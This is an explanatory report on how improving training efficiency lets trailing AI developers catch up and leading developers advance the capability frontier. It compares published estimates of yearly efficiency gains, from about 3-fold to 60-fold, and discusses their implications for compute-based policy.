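# Catch-up and frontier-advancing efficiency gains in AI, and the gap between leading and trailing developers

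## Compute, efficiency and the capability frontier

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models with very large amounts of computing power, but each year better training methods and data reduce the amount needed to reach a given level of ability. A company with the largest computers can use such an improvement to build a model more capable than any before it, while a company with fewer computers can use it to build something like what the largest company already had. How far ahead the leaders are, and for how long, depends partly on which use matters more. Several policies meant to slow the spread of dangerous abilities also depend partly on this.

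### Training compute

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the output. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the first and traditionally largest stage of training is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

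Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train GPT-4, its flagship model in March 2023. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 665 years to do this, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel. In May 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, cited an Epoch AI trend that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, and guessed that future growth would be slower, perhaps 3.5-fold.

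Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. In *post-training*, the developer shapes the pretrained model for use through worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can add a lot of capability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3.1 Pro from the earlier Kimi K3 by running reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, and replaced some of the network's layers with ones that need less compute, according to the technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

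Since late 2024 developers have also trained *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. A model's *inference compute* is the number of operations it performs in use rather than in training, and users can often choose how much of it to pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, at several effort settings. The model scored 35 on the company's index at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. Both runs used the same parameters, so a capability score is hard to interpret without the effort setting.

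Pretraining responds to compute in a regular way. Researchers track it by *loss*, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Over many orders of magnitude, loss follows a power law:

loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the minimum loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of the loss above *L*₀ by 11 percent. Each tenfold increase brings the same proportional improvement but requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Charts of this *scaling relation* therefore put compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase has the same width.

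### One shift, two readings

Loss is hard to relate to anything a user cares about, so the usual picture puts capability on the vertical axis, as measured by some broad set of tests, and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws the relation as a rising straight line. This is a simplification, since the line may well flatten at the top, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

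capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

Now suppose that someone finds a better network design, or a better way of filtering the training text. Any given capability takes less compute than before, and the whole line moves to the left. If the improvement divides the compute requirement by a factor *E*, the new line is

capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*E* × *C*)

*Effective compute* is the product *E* × *C*, where *C* is the training compute a developer uses and *E* is the efficiency gained since some reference date. It is the amount of compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods available at that date.

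In a hypothetical example, a developer using last year's methods scores 140 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. This year's methods are four times as efficient, so a developer can now reach 140 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores about 146, because 10 × log₁₀(4) is about 6. Growth in compute multiplies with growth in efficiency, so if the same developer also used 4.5 times as much compute this year, effective compute would rise 18-fold and the score would be about 153.

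In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown named two ways to describe the shift. Read as a movement to the left, it is the *access effect*, in which more actors can afford a given capability. Read vertically, it is the *performance effect*, in which every actor gets more capability for the same budget. The two effects always occur together because they describe the same shift of a single line.

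Real models show a shift of this kind, though never cleanly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 on its own capability scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140 on an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. But gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model and was scored at a high effort setting, so some of the 14-point gain came from inference compute rather than more efficient training. Methods also differ between developers at any one time. On Epoch AI's estimates, which it marks as speculative, xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and scored 147, while OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ and scored 150. If those figures are roughly right, the two companies were on different lines.

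The picture's other weakness is its assumption that the line keeps its slope when it moves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of training sizes. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the lines diverge as compute grows, no single *E* describes the gain, and a method can be worth more to a developer with a large budget than to one with a small budget. These training runs were tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain how far the pattern continues at larger scales.

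Effective compute is also hard to add up across training stages. Developers publish little about what they spend on post-training, and Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an influential estimate of efficiency gains, covers only pretraining.

### Capability indices

No single test can serve as the scale for the vertical axis for long. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are too close to distinguish them, and older models would all have scored about zero on a test hard enough for today's models. A *capability index* therefore combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one number.

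The Epoch AI version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics behind school examinations where different pupils sit different papers. Every model has a capability *K* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, on the same scale. In the standard form of such a model the expected score is

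score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*K* − *D*)))

where *s* says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. The procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, from the cases where several models took the same tests. A model of 2023 and a model of 2026 may have no benchmark in common, and the models in between link them.

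The index's units are arbitrary, set by Epoch AI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A 10-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon*, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually finish. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can train with the tests in mind, and a model that excels in one field may get a modest overall score.

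Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index differently, from nine evaluations with fixed weights. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in October 2026, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The size of the gap depends on the tests as well as the models, so this increase is not evidence that open-weight models suddenly fell further behind.

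### Open-weight models, leaders and followers

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Other models stay on their developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers. A developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone who downloads them gets the model's capability without using any compute for training.

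Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. 问舟 points out that this is too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. A company with a modest cluster of servers could run the model.

The leading developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set an ECI record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two models at the top of the ECI. They also hold the first two places in the Intelligence Index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

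The three rank differently on other measures. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 difficult professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 percent, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9 percent. The paper adds that safety filters, which block some requests about biology and computer security, lower the scores of the top two. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google ranked first and Meta fourth in the third week of November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Arena votes measure user preference, which is a less direct guide to ability than graded tasks.

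All these rankings cover only models available to the public, but the frontier also includes models that are not. Google gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Between those dates, the public rankings understated Google's position.

The best-known followers are Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Z.ai with GLM, and Tencent. Several of them publish their weights, but Chinese and open-weight models overlap only in part, though people often treat them as the same category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The leaders also have access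 to far more hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

On the made-up line from earlier, a leader that spends 10²⁶ FLOP scores 150, and a follower that spends 10²⁵ scores 140. If methods then become ten times as efficient for both at once, the follower rises to 150, matching the leader's earlier score, but the leader rises to 160 and is still 10 points ahead.

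The follower's 150 matters most to someone worried about a particular capability. If a model at that level can help a novice make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger. The leader's advantage has only delayed it, and a rule that covers only training runs above a fixed amount of compute will miss more and more of the models it was written for. Someone concerned with which company or country has the strongest systems will care more about the 10-point gap. On that view, efficiency gains don't weaken the leader's position, and limits on a rival's chip supply remain useful however efficient training becomes.

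The gap stays the same in the example only because both developers get the same gain on the same day. In practice, a follower may get a new method late or lack the compute to benefit fully from it. It may also save money in ways that don't help the leader, such as training on the leader's outputs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) therefore treats the falling cost of matching existing models separately from gains that extend the frontier. Whether cheaper training mainly helps followers catch up or leaders pull ahead depends on the size of each kind of gain and who can use it. This determines how much time a lead provides for safety work and which policies can extend it.

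## Catch-up gains and frontier-advancing gains defined

In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguished catch-up gains from frontier-advancing gains, both of which researchers had been calling "algorithmic progress". Catch-up gains reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, and researchers can measure them using release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier-advancing gains are what better methods add at the frontier. They are much harder to measure because researchers have to compare real models with models that nobody trained.

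### Catch-up gains

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with a training run of X FLOP. The catch-up question is how soon anyone can reach the same capability with less than X. To make this exact, let *M*(*K*, *t*) be the smallest amount of training compute that anyone has used, up to date *t*, to train a model of capability *K* or better. The *catch-up gain* at that capability between an earlier date *t*₁ and a later date *t*₂ is

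catch-up gain = *M*(*K*, *t*₁) / *M*(*K*, *t*₂)

In the earlier example, the compute needed for a score of 140 fell to a quarter, so the gain at 140 is fourfold. The formula can't be applied to a capability that no model had reached by the earlier date.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and they trained later designs until each one matched its accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, a 44-fold gain. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. AlexNet was close to its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training, and if its creators had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold gain.

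The inputs can be observed in principle, but often only roughly. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers some of its figures from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The result also depends on the capability chosen. The 2024 essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites work on image recognition in which the time it took for the required compute to halve differed tenfold between accuracy levels.

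### Frontier-advancing gains

A *frontier-advancing gain* is an improvement in methods or data that lets the best-resourced developers reach capabilities no model had before. MIRI quantifies it by assuming some rate of growth in compute and asking how much faster the best capability rises because of better methods. This is difficult because leaders usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time.

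Suppose the leader is the developer from the earlier example, whose score rose from 140 to about 153 with 4.5 times as much compute and methods four times as efficient. Last year's methods would have scored about 147 with the larger compute budget, so the new methods account for roughly 6 of the 13 points. The 147 is a calculated figure, and checking it would require using 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on methods that are already out of date. Reaching 153 with those methods would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

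Hernandez and Brown built their version of effective compute on the same comparison. They imagined researchers "scaling up" the models of 2012 to match those of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. The efficiency gain is the compute this would have taken divided by the compute the 2018 models actually used. They first considered asking what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a huge computer, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. They noted that one substitute would be to have able physicists and mathematicians work on the problems without access to modern results, but that this would be very expensive.

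MIRI points out that if someone had done an enormous training run in 2012, the comparison would now be an ordinary catch-up measurement. Researchers could calculate the ratio between the training compute of that model and of a new one with the same capability.

In practice, researchers often use a catch-up figure in place of a frontier-advancing one. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain, measured from classifiers that matched AlexNet. They thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low. A measurement that begins with AlexNet leaves out gains from the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Their other example was the board game Go, where they guessed that DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, could have needed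 1,000 or more times as much compute to match the later program AlphaGo. Nobody built a DQN that large, so catch-up data don't include this gain.

The borrowed figure can also be too high, because a follower has two advantages that the leader lacked when it first reached the capability. The follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability, and it knows from the start that the goal is achievable.

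The usual alternative is to train small models with the old methods at several sizes, fit a scaling relation and extrapolate. The result depends on how far the relation is extrapolated, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two results from Gundlach and colleagues: efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually followed between 2017 and 2025, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. An estimate of frontier-advancing gains is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much growth in compute it assumes.

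Comparing methods from two dates can also be misleading. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra compute that 2020's methods would need to match 2024's results from the compute that 2024's methods save in matching 2020's results. The two factors are equal if the old and new lines on the chart are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap between the lines is wider at the 2024 level than at the 2020 level, so a catch-up measurement made at the 2020 level will understate the new methods' gains at the frontier.

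### Chip prices, token prices and adoption

Both definitions measure compute in FLOP, so chip prices don't affect either one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* splits the cost of a model into two steps: hardware turns dollars into operations, and methods turn operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve only the hardware step, so they don't show that a developer has learned to train more efficiently. They still matter to anyone tracking access, because they make existing capabilities affordable to more people.

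Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, offers a rough guess at the causes: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that keeps the chips busier, and 8 from better training text. Only the algorithms and the text reduce the number of operations, so on that guess the catch-up gain is about 40-fold in FLOP, compared with 600-fold in cost.

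Prices per token are an even worse guide because they include the seller's profit. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's larger margins. A model that takes less compute to train can also cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it writes many more tokens per answer.

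Adoption is separate from both kinds of gain. A hospital that starts using a two-year-old model spreads the use of a capability without changing the resources needed to train a model that has it. Adoption can also be slow. Hernandez and Brown note that about 30 years passed between the start of the information technology era and the point when more than half of American homes had a personal computer.

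### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched it four months later. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six of them.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published the details. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch AI adds roughly 6 × 10²³ for the main round of reinforcement learning, though that could be off by a factor of two. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on the reasoning stage. OpenAI has not published training compute for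 either model, so Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's from benchmark scores.

Taken at face value, this is a tenfold catch-up gain, because a capability that first appeared at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was available a few months later at a tenth of that. This doesn't show that DeepSeek had become ten times as efficient as OpenAI, because the o1 figure is the compute OpenAI used, which may be well above the least it would have needed by January 2025. Epoch AI guessed at the time that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American developers in efficiency.

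R1 also used methods DeepSeek developed itself, such as a design that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. If a leading developer adopts such a method in a larger training run, the method can also help advance the frontier.

### A leader's "mini" models

Leading developers often sell a smaller, cheaper version of their best model. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A mini model makes a catch-up gain when it reaches a level of capability that previously required a larger model, even though no follower is involved.

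These models are usually made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is a gain of about 30-fold if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and if BERT's training compute is included, DistilBERT took more compute than BERT. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that distillation and synthetic data can use substantial compute that a count of pretraining alone would miss.

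The relevant compute is the extra amount used for the small model if someone can already use the large one, and the total for both models if they can't. To count as a catch-up gain, the small model must also be as good as the large one. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but Epoch AI notes that mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. A small model that matches its teacher on mathematics but falls short on facts is a catch-up gain only in mathematics.

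### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP and the first in MIRI's data to score at least 45 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored at least 45. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for Claude. The formula therefore gives a catch-up gain of about 14-fold in a week, or between 5-fold and 42-fold given the uncertainty about Claude.

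Anthropic must have developed its methods well before Grok 3 came out, and xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, so training did not become 14 times as efficient in that week. The AlexNet measurement had a mild form of the same problem, because extra compute used at the start looks like progress later on. Missing data makes the problem worse. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and perhaps with less compute, but MIRI left it out because there was no good estimate of its compute.

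A better starting point would be the least compute with which any developer could have reached the capability when it first appeared. That is a counterfactual too, so catch-up gains are somewhat less observable than the definition suggests. An analyst can still check whether a result depends on one inefficiently trained model. When MIRI excluded Grok 3, the compute requirement at that capability level still fell steeply.

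### Reasoning training

Some methods, such as reasoning training, clearly produce both kinds of gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, finds the compute that corresponds to o1's score, and divides it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ratio was about nine. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

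This was a frontier-advancing gain for OpenAI because o1 could do things that earlier models could not. Several other developers trained reasoning models within months, and the same method let them reach an existing capability with fewer resources.

Some of the ninefold gain comes from inference compute. In a similar comparison between two Claude models, training and longer answers contributed about equally. The gain also varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Where the estimated multiple is very large, the hypothetical GPT-4o could not be built, because there isn't enough text to train it on.

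*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and lists reasoning training among the changes that "efficiency" doesn't really measure. That may well be right, and it is a reason not to express the gain from reasoning training as a multiple, but the gain can still be frontier-advancing. A method that leads to capabilities no model had before has advanced the frontier, whether or not anyone can express the advance as an amount of compute.

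### If the leader vanished

The definitions leave out how much a follower's progress depends on the leader, which matters for forecasting. One way to assess this is to ask which of the follower's gains would continue if the leading developers disappeared, along with their staff, unpublished research and models.

Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient: inventing methods, copying the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. If the follower lost access to the leader's new methods and models, it would still invent its own methods, and it would keep copying the leader's until it ran out of those already revealed. Its training on the leader's outputs would end almost at once, except on outputs it had saved.

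If OpenAI had vanished on the day R1 came out, DeepSeek could have continued much of its progress, because it would still have had its network design, its reinforcement learning procedure and the knowledge that reasoning training works. By contrast, without GPT-5 or another strong teacher, nobody could make the next model after GPT-5-mini in the same way. If xAI had closed a week before releasing Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have come out just the same. Under the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still has a large catch-up gain, although Anthropic's model owed little or nothing to xAI's.

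The test is therefore useful for judging what a fast catch-up rate implies. If a follower cuts the cost of matching the leader tenfold in a year, mostly by training on the leader's outputs, there is little reason to expect it to keep up that pace once it has caught up. It might keep up the pace if it made the same cut with its own inventions.

However, the test doesn't match the two definitions. If a follower invents a method entirely by itself while still behind, that is a catch-up gain, but it would still happen if the leader disappeared. The follower's gains would then count as catch-up until it passed the leader's last model, after which the same line of research would advance the frontier.

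The test also works badly when a follower catches up and then overtakes. Epoch AI argues that copying and training on outputs mainly help a follower catch up and that only invention can put it ahead, but that catching up makes it easier to get ahead later. For example, a follower might copy reasoning training, reach the leader's level, and then take the lead with an improvement of its own. At the time of copying, the test would class the gain from reasoning training as dependent on the leader. A year later, the frontier would depend partly on the copied method, and the former leader might be copying the follower's improvement.

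The three routes are also hard to separate inside a company. A follower's engineers may use the leader's model to write code and analyse experiments, and without it their own inventions would probably come more slowly too.

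## How fast each kind of progress has been

Estimates of the yearly catch-up gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. At 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. At 60-fold, the same reduction would take less than 14 months. Nobody has measured frontier-advancing gains as directly, though OpenAI published some useful data in November 2026.

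### How researchers calculate a yearly rate

Researchers usually work in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. If the compute needed for a capability falls by *r* orders of magnitude a year, then

yearly gain = 10^*r*

halving time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / *r*

MIRI's highest headline figure is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, reaching the same score a year later would take about 1/57 of the compute, and the compute needed would halve about every two months. A 10-fold yearly gain would halve it every 3.6 months, and a 3-fold gain about every 7.5 months.

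One way to find *r* is to fix a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. A straight line through the successive records gives the rate. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It closely follows the definition of a catch-up gain, but few models set a record, so each line has only a handful of points.

The other way is to fit a statistical model of capability, compute and date to data from many AI models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the ECI, used the straight line from the first section, capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*). It first estimated the slope *b* from families of models that share the same methods and differ mainly in training compute. It then held *b* fixed, calculated *a* for every other model and measured how fast *a* rose over time.

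The estimated yearly efficiency gain depends heavily on *b*, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If *a* rises by 8 points a year and *b* is 10, the yearly gain is 10^(8/10), or about 6-fold. If *b* is 6, the yearly gain is 10^(8/6), or about 21-fold. Because its lines are parallel, a model of this form also gives the same rate at every capability level, so it can't separate catch-up gains from frontier-advancing ones.

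### The older 3-fold estimate

For a long time the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year. They later recalculated the 95 percent confidence interval with more data, and it runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study covers only pretraining and its data end before the first reasoning models, so its figure is best treated as a historical estimate.

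Studies of this kind also make the questionable assumption that every developer has equally good methods on any given date. In one of Epoch AI's models, for example, the quality of methods depends only on the date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is again about 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

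### MIRI's 16-fold and 60-fold estimates

In December 2025 MIRI applied the record-line approach to newer models. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, which averaged ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index.

| Score reached | Models setting a record | First and last record | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
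| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
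| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6-fold |

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year. MIRI also averaged the rates in orders of magnitude, using subjective weights that ignore scores of 50 and above, and got 57-fold, which it rounded to 60. The median is the safer summary, because much of the difference between the two results comes from the line at a score of 45, which starts with Grok 3. Without that line, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

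As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. MIRI added 10 percent for post-training, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴. It estimated 7.8 × 10²³ for the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, an 11-fold reduction. At the trend rate of 57-fold a year, a reduction of that size should take 7.1 months, and the newer model had already surpassed the older one after 7.5. The pair fits the trend, but MIRI chose it partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier at release, so it is weak evidence of what is typical.

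### Objections and replies

A critic of the MIRI analysis first argued that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated its estimate. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later progress look too fast. When MIRI repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point about those two models but still thought the drop in the average was large for so small a change in the data.

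The critic also objected to the spread of the results. Depending on which models MIRI included, individual trend lines gave rates from 1.2-fold to more than 10¹⁶-fold a year. The absurdly high rates appear when the data include Grok 4, because GPT-5 matched it about a month later with far less compute, and a line through the two extrapolates that one-month drop to a full year. MIRI replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any exact number, but that most of the results are still well above 3-fold. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, and found 16- to 26-fold reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls.

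Errors in the compute data tend to push the estimate up. The method uses the model with the least compute at each score, so a figure that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year until MIRI corrected the compute figures for a couple of small models. The data are also probably incomplete at the lowest scores. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of those marks earlier. MIRI therefore gave the lines at 5 and 10 less weight.

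The data leave out many closed models, such as o1, and MIRI accepted that this can exaggerate the rate, as it may have done at Grok 3's level. The critic expected missing models to lower the estimate more often than they raise it. This would happen if the most efficient recent models are closed, because the data would not include their gains.

Developers may also train with the benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models score higher than their general ability warrants. MIRI acknowledged this as an important limitation. Epoch AI thinks it justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models show some of the same improvement on other tasks. Neither organisation has measured the effect.

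The disagreement over inference compute is harder to settle with better data, because the answer depends on the purpose of the estimate. MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so higher running costs offset some of the apparent saving in training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B, and MIRI put the cost at about $38 versus $3.40. MIRI argued that such sums are small for someone planning serious harm, and cited a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that the models of the time were far from being able to cause a catastrophe, so analysts should look at economically useful tasks, where these costs do matter. The extra cost is a minor correction when estimating who could train a dangerous model, but it is important to a business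 choosing a model for millions of routine requests.

With all this in mind, MIRI settled on 20-fold a year as its overall view, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Other estimates

Using its main method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated progress at 6-fold a year, with confidence intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold across different model families. A simpler regression gave 20-fold, with an interval from 7-fold to 40-fold. The record-line approach, tried in an appendix, gave a median of about 10-fold, with individual lines between 2-fold and 400-fold, but the researchers considered this result unreliable because they had so little data. MIRI pointed out that the main method depends on a slope from just 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama, and that the appendix used more models. The criticism seems fair, and the main method's greater complexity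 is not a reason to favor its 6-fold figure.

The paper's main analysis also leaves out distilled models. MIRI objected that followers will normally be able to use existing models to train new ones, so a measure of catch-up should include that benefit. But the paper's results were similar when distilled models were included.

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency, counting both pretraining and post-training, improved 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It based this partly on rough agreement between different methods and partly on individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, that improvement corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

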